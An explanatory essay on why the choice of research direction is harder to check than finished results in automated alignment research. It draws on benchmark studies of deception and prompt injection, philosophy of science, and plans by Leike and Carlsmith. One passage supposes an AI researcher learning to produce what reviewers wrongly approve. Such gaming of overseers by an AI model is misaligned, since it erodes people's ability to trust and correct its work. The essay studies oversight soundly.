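# Judging the choice of research direction versus checking finished results in automated AI research

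## What is the difference between judging a research direction and checking a result?

An automated researcher is an AI system that proposes, runs and reports research with little human help. Developers usually build one by giving a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, tools to search the literature, write code and train other models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes AI agents that propose ideas, run experiments and iterate on the open problem of how to train a strong model when the only supervision comes from a weaker one. This problem is part of alignment research, which tries to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Wen and colleagues want to automate such work because the field has far more promising directions than people to pursue them.

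Checking a result means examining a claim from finished work, such as an experiment, a proof or a method. The people who oversee an automated researcher can rerun the code, read it line by line, or test the claim on new data. A research direction is a choice of question, agenda or method, and they have to judge it before there is any finished work to examine. This requires them to estimate what the work would find and how much it would matter, and then compare that with options that nobody may ever try.

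### Seven choices behind one number

Suppose a laboratory has a language model that sometimes misleads its users, and asks an AI system to make the model less deceptive. Two days later the AI system returns a retrained model and a short report. On a public test of honesty, the share of honest answers has risen from 40% to 85%. The laboratory made some of the seven choices that led to this result, and the AI system made the rest.

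| Choice | In the example | What a reviewer can check at once | What stays open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Work on deception | Who else works on it, and what they have published | Whether another agenda would have reduced more risk |
| Problem | Lying when a user applies pressure | Whether the model does this, and how often | Whether this form of deception is the one that matters |
| Metric | Share of honest answers on a public test | Whether the scoring code works and the answer key is right | Whether a higher score means less deception outside the test |
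| Method | Retrain the model on its own truthful answers | Whether the code matches the description | Whether an untried method would have done better |
| Experiment | Three training runs, compared with the original model | Whether the gain appears again on a rerun | Whether a different experiment would have exposed a flaw |
| Interpretation | "The model has become more honest" | Whether the difference is larger than chance | Whether the explanation is right, and how far it reaches |
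| Write-up | A report to the laboratory | Whether the numbers match the logs | Whether something missing would change the reader's mind |

The checks available for choices at the top of the table barely test whether the choice was a good one. For example, a list of published work on deception can't establish whether deception is worth the next two days of research. Checks towards the bottom answer much of what a reader wants to know. The choices also build on each other, so any flaw in a metric carries over to the experiment below it, even if the experiment itself is run flawlessly.

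A metric is a number that research sets out to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, ran a real counterpart of the invented task, and their metric shows how exact this part of the work can be. They gave AI agents ten alignment failures to reduce, one at a time, with deception among them. The agents proposed training methods, trained a small model for about half an hour per method, and tried to raise its scores on several benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with a scoring rule. For each benchmark *b* the study computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

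closed(*b*) = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

Here the baseline is the untrained model's score and the optimum is a perfect score of 1. In the invented example, the result is (0.85 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.75, which anyone with the model, the questions and the scoring code can recompute. In the real study, the best method for deception reached 82% on its combined score.

Even this arithmetic requires choosing how to combine several benchmarks into one score. Suppose method A closes 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 of the gap on three benchmarks, while method B closes 0.5 on each. The ordinary average is higher for A (0.63 to 0.50), but the geometric mean, which is the cube root of the three numbers' product, is higher for B (0.50 to 0.43). Chen and colleagues used the geometric mean because they wanted methods that improve scores on every benchmark. That preference is reasonable, but rerunning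 the code could not show that it was right.

### What an exact score leaves open

The 0.75 would be the same whether deception was the laboratory's most pressing problem or its tenth. Chen and colleagues picked failures that researchers have studied widely and that a deployed model could plausibly show. Their approach also needs benchmarks, and they acknowledge that some failures have none. A failure may be new, or may have been too minor in weaker models for anyone to build a test, and could still become dangerous in a stronger successor. Without a benchmark, an automated researcher of this type has nothing to optimise. Their deception benchmarks covered only lying when a user presses the model. On their account, lying because somebody told the model to is a different mechanism, and a repair for one need not work on the other.

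Whether the benchmark measures deception at all is a separate question. Every benchmark of this kind is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for a property nobody can measure directly, and proxies for honesty have a poor record. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) found that many tests presented as measures of honesty in fact measure accuracy, meaning how often a model's beliefs are correct. A model can sincerely repeat a mistake, or know the right answer and deny it when a user pressures it. On MASK, which was built to separate honesty from accuracy, larger models were more accurate but no more honest. Chen and colleagues used MASK for their deception work, so they avoided mistaking accuracy for honesty.

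A result can also mislead because the benchmark tests only some kinds of deception. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, define deception as output that systematically creates or maintains false beliefs. They distinguish fabrication (stating something false), omission (leaving out something relevant) and pragmatic distortion (misleading with technically true statements). Of the 50 benchmarks they surveyed, all test fabrication, nine test omission, and three touch on pragmatic distortion without making it their main subject. Omission is tested less often because the test's designer must first specify what the model should have said. In the invented example, the retrained model could stop asserting falsehoods, start leaving out inconvenient facts, and still score 85%.

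A side experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how far a score can drift from what it is meant to measure. Agents optimised a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the material it is reading. The winning method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks it closed 2.0% and −11.9%, the second of which is worse than no training at all. This is why the main study scored several benchmarks, or distinct parts of one, at once.

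The other experiment tested deception itself. An AI auditor invented new scenarios to tempt the model, and a judge graded the worst behaviour from 1 to 10 (worst). The untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the ranking lowered that to 5.4 and the top-ranked method to 5.7, a difference well within the margin of error. Raising the benchmark score from poor to middling therefore made behaviour safer, but raising it from middling to best made no difference that the audit could detect. Higher benchmark scores may stop leading to safer behaviour beyond some point, or these small models may already have been about as safe as they could get. The study audited only four methods per failure, so it can't settle which explanation is right. The audit is also a proxy. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, calls automated auditing the best alignment metric available but also "very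 imperfect".

The choice of method is hard to judge because the alternatives are usually never tried. Agents in the study tended to settle on one approach for each failure. Against power seeking, 95% of their methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. Research budgets rarely allow a second search, but Chen and colleagues ran one with a filter that rejected any proposal an AI judge found unsurprising. The resulting method for power seeking did much better under audit than the original winner, but the one for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with whatever a user believes, did worse. A reviewer who had seen only the original winners could not have known for which failure a better method was available.

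A report may also leave out side effects. Making a model more honest can damage its other abilities, so the study checked for damage in mathematics, college-level knowledge and instruction-following. Scores on the instruction-following test fell for all ten failures, by roughly 10 to 12 points for deception and four others. Every method still passed because the test had too few questions to distinguish drops of that size from noise. Chen and colleagues report this openly and add that their methods may harm abilities they did not measure. In the invented example, the laboratory's report could be accurate in every line but omit that the model now follows instructions less well.

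### Research taste

Researchers use the term "research taste" for the ability to judge which problems and experiments are worth pursuing before their outcomes are known. Definitions vary, which matters when someone claims that an AI system has research taste. Olah (2021), in *Research Taste Exercises*, uses the term to mean roughly the ability to choose good problems, and notes that a real test of an idea often takes months, so a researcher gets only a few pieces of feedback a year. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, define it more broadly, as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results.

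Jaffe and Sherburn's benchmark covers only part of that definition. It gives the AI system a fixed problem and a fixed scoring function, then measures how efficiently the system uses computing time to improve the score. This measures experimental taste, and the best system they tested has more of it than their human experts. They say that they do not measure how systems pick problems. They also note that researchers at the frontier usually have to build their own measure of progress, which is often imperfect.

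*TastyBench*, an earlier attempt at a benchmark, separates strategic from tactical taste by comparing research to mountain climbing. Strategic taste is picking which mountain to climb, either by choosing a problem or by noticing that an odd result deserves its own project. Tactical taste is choosing how to climb it, by designing experiments and analyzing results. In the invented example, deciding to work on deception rather than power seeking takes strategic taste, while working out the details of the training takes tactical taste. The best deception method in the study by Chen and colleagues used pairs of examples that were identical except that one contained a true statement and the other a false one. Without the true statements, the model might simply have learned to contradict whatever a user said. An overseer can test a design decision like this within an hour by training with and without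 the pairs.

There is no equally quick test for strategic taste, so measuring it also requires a proxy. *TastyBench* uses citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations after publication. The paper describes this proxy as flawed because citations may reflect famous authors or access to computing power, and because published papers are mostly the ones whose experiments worked.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

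A second vocabulary describes the tasks rather than the skill. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task has clear evaluation criteria, and experts reliably agree on the right answer. The paper's examples are proving a theorem and writing the code for an experiment. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer, for example when judging what a paper implies.

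A fuzzy task, meaning one without clear criteria, can still be easy to judge. Hardly anyone could write down exact rules for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, yet people judge it correctly at a glance. Bowkis and colleagues are concerned with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, where human judgement is also systematically flawed. One of their examples is deciding how much an experiment on a deliberately misbehaving model reveals about a different, more advanced one. Another is steering a body of research, which includes deciding which directions are worth pursuing and whether the research as a whole is broad enough. Their argument that automated alignment research could mislead people even when no AI system intends it relies heavily on such tasks.

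On this spectrum, recomputing the 0.75 is a crisp task. Judging whether the report to the laboratory is clearly written is fuzzy but easy. Judging whether deception was the right target is fuzzy and hard to supervise, because a reviewer can be confident but wrong, and nothing in the report would reveal the mistake.

Leike agrees that applying research taste is a fuzzy task that nobody yet knows how to evaluate reliably, but says that decisions of taste take up only a very small fraction of the time his colleagues spend on alignment research. That is probably true, and it is a good reason to expect large gains from automating everything else. It is weaker evidence about how much the decisions matter, because a lab can choose a target in an afternoon and then spend months of computing time pursuing it.

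Directions and results differ only in degree, because finished work contains many small choices of direction. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which one AI system probes another for bad behaviour. Even in this seemingly well-defined task, a person or an AI system has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the test environment, how to read an ambiguous transcript and how to present the findings. A reviewer who reruns the code repeats these decisions without examining them.

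A reviewer can check many things about a proposal before any training begins. In the study by Chen and colleagues, agents had to write a short paper without results before each training run, giving the motivation, the training objective, the data and at least five references. An AI monitor compared the paper with the code and blocked the run if they differed. The researchers had also confirmed in advance that the model had room to improve on each benchmark, and that each benchmark had enough questions to separate a real gain from noise. Choosing between two proposals that pass these checks still requires predicting which one will be worth more.

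## Why is a choice of direction harder to check than a result?

Checking a choice of research direction the way one checks a result would require knowing how the chosen work turns out in the long run and how the rejected work would have turned out. An overseer can't know either when the choice is made, and has nothing to rerun. The common claim that evaluating research is easier than producing it therefore applies much better to results than to directions.

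The payoff from a research direction can take a very long time to arrive. *The Pursuitworthiness of Experiments* (Fischer, 2025) uses particle colliders as its case study because a decision about one can shape research agendas for several decades. A new programme also can't be judged by its past success, since, as *What Should We Do in Science?* points out, it has had little chance to succeed before anyone develops it. Automated researchers shorten part of the wait because they can finish an experiment in hours. But if a laboratory works on deception because it expects the problem to get worse in more capable models, it won't learn whether it was right until those models exist.

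A choice of direction is harder to check than a result because the rejected options produce no evidence. A laboratory that chooses to study deception over power seeking ends up with a report on deception and nothing on power seeking, so even a striking success can't show that it chose well. The missing work may also make it harder to find errors in the work that was done. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend, in *Consolations for the Specialist* (1970), argued that facts alone rarely overturn a theory, and that it usually takes a rival theory to reveal its faults. One of his examples is Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. It conflicts with the second law of thermodynamics as physicists first understood it, but they needed the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, to use it as a refutation. By the same reasoning, a laboratory that funds only one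 account of why models deceive may never find out what is wrong with that account.

Luck and other people's later work also affect the outcome. A sound direction can fail because a tool it needs does not exist yet, and someone judging it at that point would see a failure. Feyerabend points out that there was no reason to expect the right theory of how the eye sees through a telescope to arrive at the same time as Copernican astronomy and the telescope. He says that fields that depend on each other often develop at different speeds, and that early evidence against a theory may only reflect a gap in a neighbouring field.

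A direction's value also depends on what other teams are working on. Suppose two safety problems matter equally, and any team has a 30% chance of solving the first and a 20% chance of solving the second, independently of other teams. If two teams are already working on the first problem, the chance that at least one of them solves it is 51%. A third team would raise this to about 66%, a gain of 15 percentage points. The same team would add 20 points on the second problem, which nobody is working on. The second problem is therefore the better choice for the third team, though the same proposal to work on the first would have been better when nobody was working on either.

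Finally, the standard of success can change while research is under way. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren and colleagues showed that many supposed tests of honesty mostly measured accuracy. A research group that had spent two years raising scores on those tests would have lost much of its apparent success, even though every experiment could still be reproduced. In *The Philosophy of Progress*, Laudan (1981) describes how, over the history of science, researchers have changed their aims, their methods for handling experimental error and the weight they give to surprising predictions.

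### How many projects it takes to compare two directions

Even if projects finished quickly, everyone agreed on what counts as success, and a laboratory had the resources to try both directions, it would still have to work out whether a direction succeeded because it was a good choice or because of luck.

Say that projects in direction A succeed 10% of the time and projects in direction B 5% of the time. The laboratory wants a test with 80% power, meaning that it would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. It also wants to work at the 5% significance level, so that if the directions were equally good, it would wrongly report a difference only one time in twenty. The usual approximation for the number of completed projects in each direction is:

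n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The significance level fixes z₁ at 1.96 and the power fixes z₂ at 0.84, so the first factor is about 7.85. Filling in the rest gives:

n = 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025 ≈ 432

The laboratory needs about 430 completed projects in each direction to detect that one is twice as productive as the other. If the rates were 10% and 9%, it would need about 13,500 in each.

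Few organisations ever run close to that many projects. With ten projects in each direction, A comes out ahead slightly less than half the time. The two tie about a third of the time, usually because neither has produced anything, and B comes out ahead more than a sixth of the time. A research manager who chooses a direction based on ten projects in each is relying mostly on chance.

The same formula shows why results take so much less work to check. In the invented example of the previous section, a laboratory's model rose from 40% to 85% honest answers. Telling those two rates apart takes about 15 test questions per model, although the approximation is rough for numbers this small. The difference is larger here, and each observation is an answer that takes seconds rather than a whole project. At half an hour a run, the pace in the study by Chen and colleagues, repeating all three training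 runs would take an hour and a half.

Automation could make the comparison practical when a benchmark score is enough to judge whether a project succeeded. At two days a project, one automated researcher would need almost five years to complete 864 projects, but a hundred working in parallel would finish in under three weeks. Automation helps much less when success means that a finding still holds for a later generation of models, because running more projects in parallel doesn't make that generation arrive any sooner.

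The calculation also understates the difficulty in two ways. It assumes that projects succeed or fail independently, but projects in one direction tend to share methods and assumptions, and therefore flaws. If projects came in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the laboratory would need 1.9 times as many, or about 820 in each direction. The calculation also counts every success equally. If a success in direction B were worth ten times as much as one in A, projects in B would be worth five times as much on average, but even a perfectly run comparison of success rates would pick A.

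### Accepting a theory and pursuing it

Philosophers of science have worked on this problem for half a century, mostly with physics in mind. Larry Laudan's *Progress and Its Problems* (1977) distinguishes accepting a theory from pursuing it. Accepting a theory means treating it as if it were true, which requires evidence. Pursuing it means spending effort on developing and testing it, which a scientist can reasonably do without believing it.

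In *Rationally warranted promise*, Duerr and Fischer (2025) argue that analogies and rules of thumb are poor grounds for accepting a theory but respectable grounds for exploring one. They also argue that incompatible theories can deserve pursuit at the same time. So a proposal is not mistaken just because it rests on a loose analogy or contradicts another proposal that the laboratory already funds, though a reviewer would have reason to object to a finished result on either ground.

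Laudan also offered a rule for deciding which research tradition to pursue. A research tradition is a family of theories that share assumptions about what the world contains and how to study it. In the account Moser (1991) gives in *Scientific Rationality and Progress*, each theory gets credit for the problems it solves, weighted by importance, and loses credit for its anomalies and conceptual difficulties. A tradition's rate of progress is how fast the balance improves, and it is always rational to pursue the tradition with the highest rate. Suppose an old tradition's balance rose from 50 to 52 over ten years while a young one's rose from 2 to 8. A scientist could keep accepting the old tradition's theories and still have good reason to work on the young one, which is improving three times as fast.

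The rule's answer depends on how an overseer weights the problems. If each problem that the young tradition solved mattered only a quarter as much, its rate would fall from 0.6 a year to 0.15, below the old tradition's 0.2, and the recommendation would reverse. Laudan conceded that his theory still needed unambiguous criteria for telling problems apart and weighing their importance. Moser makes the deeper objection that counting solved problems requires a standard for what counts as an adequate solution, so progress can't also define that standard. Laudan had answered earlier critics that people should judge rival theories by the best methodology available at the time, even if a better one later replaces it. That is sensible, and it stops people from picking whichever standard favors their own theory, but an honest judge could then give a different verdict on the same record ten years later.

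### Appraisal without a time limit

The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed judging whole research programmes by their record. His *History of Science and Its Rational Reconstructions* (1971) describes a programme as a hard core of assumptions that its members agree not to give up, surrounded by auxiliary hypotheses that they adjust when something goes wrong. They use a plan for developing the programme to choose which problems to work on next. The plan also lets them set anomalies aside as long as the work is going well.

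On his account, a programme is progressive as long as it keeps predicting new facts with some success. It degenerates when it only explains facts after somebody else has found them. For instance, followers of Copernicus predicted the phases of Venus, while followers of Tycho Brahe, who kept the Earth at the centre, explained them afterwards. The observation fits both programmes but counts as progress only for the Copernicans.

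This test judges a direction by its results and is more demanding than counting publications. But Lakatos did not think it could give quick answers, because a programme need not progress at every step, and one that has fallen far behind can still recover. He wrote that there can be no "instant" rationality in such judgements and that one can be wise "only after the event".

Feyerabend replied that a standard of this kind can't help a scientist decide whether to give up on a research direction. It has practical force only if it comes with a time limit. Otherwise nobody knows when to apply it, since what looks like decline may be the start of a long advance. But any limit is open to the same objection, because if it was right to wait that long, it may be right to wait a little longer.

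Later findings can overturn a judgment about a research direction, as a case from psychology shows. In 1974 Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, argued that the programme explaining group differences in IQ scores by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. Thirteen years later James Flynn reported that later generations scored far higher than earlier generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. Alan Musgrave and Charles Pigden, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2026), note that the supposedly degenerating programme took the lead. They write that Lakatos's theory allows for such reversals, but they call this one "at least a bit embarrassing".

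They also describe a change in the scoring rule. Lakatos at first counted a fact as new only if nobody knew it already. Einstein's general relativity got no credit under that rule for explaining a small drift in Mercury's orbit, because astronomers had known about the drift for more than fifty years. Lakatos later accepted an amendment by his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact also counts if a research programme's core was not designed to explain it. The amendment looks like an improvement, but it raised the score of Einstein's programme without any new observations.

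Lakatos answered Feyerabend that his standards were for appraising a research programme, not for advising scientists whether to leave it. He thought scientists could rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its poor record: "It is perfectly rational to play a risky game". He also thought the scores of rival programmes should be public at all times.

That answer is good for the individual scientist but weak for funders. Lakatos also said that journal editors should generally refuse papers from degenerating programmes and that research foundations should refuse to fund those programmes. This is advice, so it again raises the problem of the missing time limit. A foundation that followed it in 1974 could have cut off the environmental programme thirteen years too early. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Musgrave and Pigden find no developed reply in Lakatos's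 surviving letters and say the problem is still "very much" open.

The people who run automated researchers are in the foundation's position, because they decide where the computing time goes. Lakatos's public scoreboard would still help them by showing, for example, that a direction has produced no successful prediction for a year. They would have to decide for themselves whether a year is long enough.

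### What makes an idea worth pursuing

More recent philosophers tend to treat pursuit as an investment under uncertainty, an approach that goes back to the nineteenth-century philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Duerr and Fischer weigh the expected gain in knowledge against the expected cost. Fischer applies similar considerations to experiments, where the choice depends on how much scientists could learn, how likely the experiment is to succeed and whether they can carry it out. A simple version of the sum for one project is:

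expected worth = (chance of success × value of success) + (chance of failure × value of failure) − cost

What researchers would learn from a failure matters more than one might expect. Duerr and Fischer describe "no-lose" arguments, in which an experiment is expected to be informative whatever the result. From the 1980s, physicists argued this way for experiments at the Large Hadron Collider, because they would learn a great deal whether they found the Higgs boson or ruled it out. A reviewer can examine such an argument before anyone spends the money, and when it holds, the estimate of the chance of success hardly matters.

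In most directions, researchers learn little from a failure because it could have several explanations. If a new way of training models to be honest doesn't work, the idea may be wrong, or the researchers may have chosen poor data or too small a model. Estimating the value of such a direction therefore still depends on guessing its chance of success.

Philosophers also disagree about which features of an idea should raise that guess. Duerr and Fischer look to theoretical virtues such as explanatory power and coherence. They ask competent judges to weigh these virtues in a way that fits their verdicts on other cases, and don't expect the weighing to reduce to a calculation. *Experiment and the Pursuit of Ugly Models* (2025) defends models in particle physics and cosmology that lack the traditional virtues. On that view, depending on the state of experiment, a model can be worth pursuing because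 it is radically new or easy to test. Two careful reviewers could therefore agree on every fact in an inelegant proposal and still disagree about whether to pursue it.

Other accounts base the judgement less on a project's promise and more on its conduct, which is easier to observe. Penn and Bauer (2025), in *Judging the Worth of Pursuing*, hold that a project deserves pursuit when it responds to experiments and to other model-building around it. They contrast Ptolemaic astronomy, which placed the Earth at the centre but responded to observation, with modern pseudoscientific versions of the same idea. *Sins of inquiry* treats pursuits as practices with norms for asking and answering questions, and bases criticism on breaches of those norms. An overseer could apply either test to the logs of an automated researcher, for example by checking whether it changed course after a failed prediction.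 These tests are better at exposing bad research than at ranking good research, so they may not help a laboratory choose among ten well-conducted projects when it has computing time for only two.

### How much pilots and advance predictions can settle

The problem may be less serious than it looks, because researchers can turn part of a judgement about direction into results that somebody can check, without waiting decades to count successes. They can run a small pilot experiment, watch for early progress, or write down what they expect and see whether it happens.

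Pilots can greatly reduce the resources needed for each success. Suppose a pilot uses a tenth of the resources of a full project and looks good for 80% of the projects that would succeed and 20% of those that would fail. Of 100 projects in direction A, 10 would succeed and 90 would fail, so eight of the successes and 18 of the failures pass the pilot. If the laboratory completes only those 26, 31% succeed. The pilots and the completed projects together use the resources of 36 full projects, or 4.5 for each success, compared with ten without pilots.

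However, the laboratory has to know that the pilot catches 80% of future successes. To find out, it must finish some projects that failed their pilots, which is the work it hoped to avoid. The figure may also be much lower for directions that mature slowly. If pilots in such a direction passed only 20% of future successes, along with 20% of future failures, the laboratory would drop four out of five good projects and learn nothing about which projects will succeed. An early pilot of Copernican astronomy, run before anyone understood the telescope, might have been just as uninformative.

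Pilots work best on choices of method, where a full trial requires few enough resources to allow a second search like the one Chen and colleagues ran. Checking the choice of an agenda in the same way would require a second research programme.

Early signs of progress are useful evidence, and Lakatos's distinction between predicting an outcome and explaining it afterwards makes them more useful. Researchers can show that they predicted an outcome by registering a dated prediction before the experiment. But steady progress can lead away from the original goal. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Musgrave and Pigden recount Lakatos's criticism of Rudolf Carnap's attempt to show how evidence partially confirms scientific theories. Carnap's programme kept solving sub-problems, and sub-problems of those, so it looked busy and successful to the people working on it. They could have registered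 a correct prediction about every sub-problem and still ended up, in Lakatos's view, with technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn.

A laboratory can also test the person or AI system that chooses directions. The reviewer gives each proposal a probability of success, and the laboratory later compares these forecasts with what happened. The forecasts can cover many directions, so no single direction has to supply hundreds of projects. This works well when proposals differ widely in their chance of success. If a reviewer sorts proposals into a group that succeeds 60% of the time and a group that succeeds 10% of the time, the laboratory needs only about 11 completed projects in each group, by the formula above. If the groups succeed 10% and 5% of the time, it needs the same 430 in each as before. The laboratory also has to fund some proposals that the reviewer rated poorly,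 or it will never learn how those would have done, a problem shared by funders who rely on expert review of grant proposals.

A laboratory can answer part of Feyerabend's objection by setting a stopping date in advance, so that anyone can check whether it stopped on time. Deciding whether the date was right still requires judging the direction, and a laboratory that stops on time never collects the evidence that would have settled the question.

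None of these methods measures how much a success would matter. Two laboratories might run the same pilots and agree that a project on deception has a 30% chance of meeting its target and a project on power seeking has a 20% chance. One laboratory might choose the deception project because it thinks the two problems are equally dangerous, while the other chooses the power-seeking project because it thinks power seeking is three times as dangerous. Even if both projects met their targets, the laboratories would still disagree about which was the better choice.

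## Who chooses the direction in plans for automated alignment research, and who does so now?

In the best-known plans for automating alignment research, people choose the direction at first and AI systems gradually take over part of the choice. The plans cover in some detail how to check the AI systems and their work, but contain much less on how to check the choice of direction. Two leading developers' accounts of their own practice also contain little on checking that choice.

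### A minimum viable product for alignment

In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed that alignment researchers aim to build an AI system aligned well enough to help align more capable ones. He called this a "minimum viable product", a business term for the simplest version of a product that does its job. Researchers would use the system as a trustworthy research assistant, hand it more and more of the work, and use the results to build a better one, so they would not have to solve the whole problem themselves.

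Automating alignment research works only if people can tell good alignment research from bad. Leike argued that evaluating work is often easier than producing it. His own example concerned the choice of direction, as he found it much easier to judge whether an alignment idea was promising than to think of a good one. If so, a laboratory could ask a future model for a million ideas and keep the best. Leike makes the same claim about academic research in general in *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, which also mentions digital signatures, which anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce.

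Reviewers will make mistakes when they judge proposals for research programmes because a proposal, unlike a signature, doesn't contain everything a person needs to check it. Suppose that one idea in 10,000 is worth pursuing, and that a reviewer approves 90% of the good ideas and 1% of the rest. From a million ideas, the reviewer would approve 90 good ones and about 10,000 bad ones. Good ideas would be almost ninety times as common among the approved ideas as among the original million, but would still make up less than 1% of those approved.

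Whether such a pile is useful depends on how long each idea takes to test. If each test takes half an hour, as the training runs did in the study by Chen and colleagues, the laboratory could test all of the ideas in about 5,000 machine-hours, or a little over two days on a hundred machines. If each idea is an agenda that takes a team two years, the laboratory can try only a handful, all of which will very probably be bad. The example also assumes that the reviewer's mistakes are random. An AI system trained to win approval could learn to produce whatever the reviewer wrongly approves, and then the 1% would grow.

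Leike's fallback argument was that if people can't recognise a good alignment proposal even with AI assistance, they won't recognise one from a human colleague either, so the difficulty would block progress with or without automation.

A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team to pursue the idea. The team, led by Leike and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, planned to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then run it on vast amounts of computing power. It gave itself four years to work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured when it made the announcement.

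OpenAI's team planned to search automatically for bad behaviour in its models and to examine their internal workings. It would also train some models to be misaligned on purpose, to see whether its methods caught them. These checks could show that an automated researcher is safe to use, but a well-behaved researcher can still choose poor questions, and OpenAI described no test for that. The team would succeed if its evidence and arguments convinced other researchers, which is also a judgement of finished work.

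Leike intended to automate the choice of direction. In *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, he separated ordinary machine-learning work, such as running experiments, from decisions about which experiments to run and what to do after finishing a paper. He expected the wider industry to automate the running of experiments anyway. His team's job was to automate the decisions, and he agreed with Filan that these included the choice of research directions. He thought automating them would have a very large effect because experts disagree so much about which directions are promising.

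That disagreement also makes it hard to train an AI system to choose well. Leike proposed that people reward a proposal when it arrives, before the project is finished, by asking "does this look like a good direction" and whether it beats anything they would have thought of. He compared this to work at OpenAI in which rewarding each step of a mathematical proof trained a model better than rewarding only the final answer. The comparison is only partly apt, because a mathematician can see whether a step is valid without knowing how the proof ends, whereas the worth of the next experiment depends on what it finds and what other people do with it. People would have evaluated directions under the 2023 plan, but only by how promising they looked when proposed.

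Leike thought it was very unclear whether step-by-step feedback could compete with training on final outcomes, but he was willing to accept a weaker AI researcher if he could trust it. He also expected that nobody would be able to look at all the work of AI systems that might amount to millions of researchers, though some people would still have to follow, at a high level, what the systems were trying to do.

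The team lasted ten months. In May 2024 both leaders left and OpenAI folded the work into its other research teams, according to Axios' *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (2024). Leike complained publicly that the company had put too little computing power into the problem, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that there was a lot more to do. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited sources who said that the company never delivered the promised share. Allocating computing power is also a choice of direction, because a team can't pursue even a well-chosen agenda without enough of it.

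### Where an agenda falls in Carlsmith's scheme

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith examines which kinds of alignment research people can evaluate. In what he calls number-go-up research, they check whether a clear numerical measure has improved. In normal science, such as biology or physics, they also ask whether an experiment was well run, whether an explanation fits the data and what would be worth testing next. Those questions are fuzzier, but scientists keep correcting their answers through experiments and mathematics, and they have a good record of reaching agreement.

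Carlsmith uses "conceptual research" to mean work that neither experiments nor formal proofs can settle by the time someone has to evaluate it. People evaluate it by thinking and arguing, as they do in philosophy and futurism, and they often continue to disagree. The category depends on how the work can be evaluated, not on how much imagination it took. Carlsmith excludes Einstein's theory of relativity because physicists could check its mathematics and predictions.

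In the earlier invented example, raising the share of honest answers from 40% to 85% is number-go-up research. Finding out whether the model became more honest or only learned the style of the test is normal science, since researchers could distinguish the two with another experiment. Whether studying deception was a better use of the laboratory's time than studying power seeking is a conceptual question, which later events may settle, but not before the laboratory has to choose.

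Carlsmith does not treat the choice of direction as a separate category, and his scheme splits research taste into experimental taste and problem selection. He lists prioritising between experiments among the skills of empirical science, which people have a good record of judging. He discusses research agendas, high-level strategies and priorities between whole projects under conceptual work, where people's record as judges is poor.

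The boundary can shift over time. Carlsmith points out that researchers could once only theorise about AI systems that deceive their trainers, and can now test some of those theories on real models. These tests help only laboratories that choose an agenda after the tests become available.

He proposes automating empirical alignment research first, then using it to make conceptual work easier to evaluate. Automated researchers could run huge numbers of experiments on scalable oversight, which means using AI systems to help people evaluate work they could not evaluate well alone. For instance, a laboratory could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other specialties could reach those results with the model's help. It could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI assistance helps people find them,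 or have models forecast events that happened after their training data ends.

These are good experiments, and if they worked they would make many kinds of research easier to trust. But most of them start from a question somebody has already chosen and measure whether people reach the right answer. Forecasting comes closer to testing that choice, because choosing an agenda involves predicting which dangers will grow. Still, even an excellent forecaster has been scored only on events that took place, not on what a rejected agenda would have found.

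The order of work also affects who chooses the research direction in the meantime. Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that people won't need major conceptual advances to build the first AI system that matches top experts at all of alignment research. They would mostly need much more empirical work of the kind they already do, plus a limited amount of conceptual work that they could largely do themselves. Setting priorities is part of that conceptual work. Carlsmith wants automation because human researchers are slow and scarce, but under his proposal they would be choosing priorities for a far larger workforce.

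He adds that people could stay involved without delaying the research by letting a fully automated process run, evaluating the work as it appears, and intervening only when they find a problem. This is a sensible way to catch faulty experiments, but it is much less likely to catch a missing line of research, because reviewers see only the work that was done.

Carlsmith also separates judging an output from judging the process that produced it. To decide whether to trust a string theory textbook, a reader could work through the physics or check the authors' reputations and the peer review. Most real evaluation mixes the two. This weakens Leike's fallback argument, because people who assess a human colleague's proposal usually also have some evidence about the colleague. For example, they may know that she is trying to do good research and not just to please them. Similar evidence about an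 AI system is harder to get, so people might recognise good proposals from colleagues but not from an AI.

A laboratory may only be able to judge a choice of research direction by the process behind it, since the results come much later. It would then need grounds for trusting the AI system's choices in general. It could study how the system behaves on shorter projects and assume that good judgement there carries over to longer ones. That assumption is hard to test for the longest projects, which matter most here.

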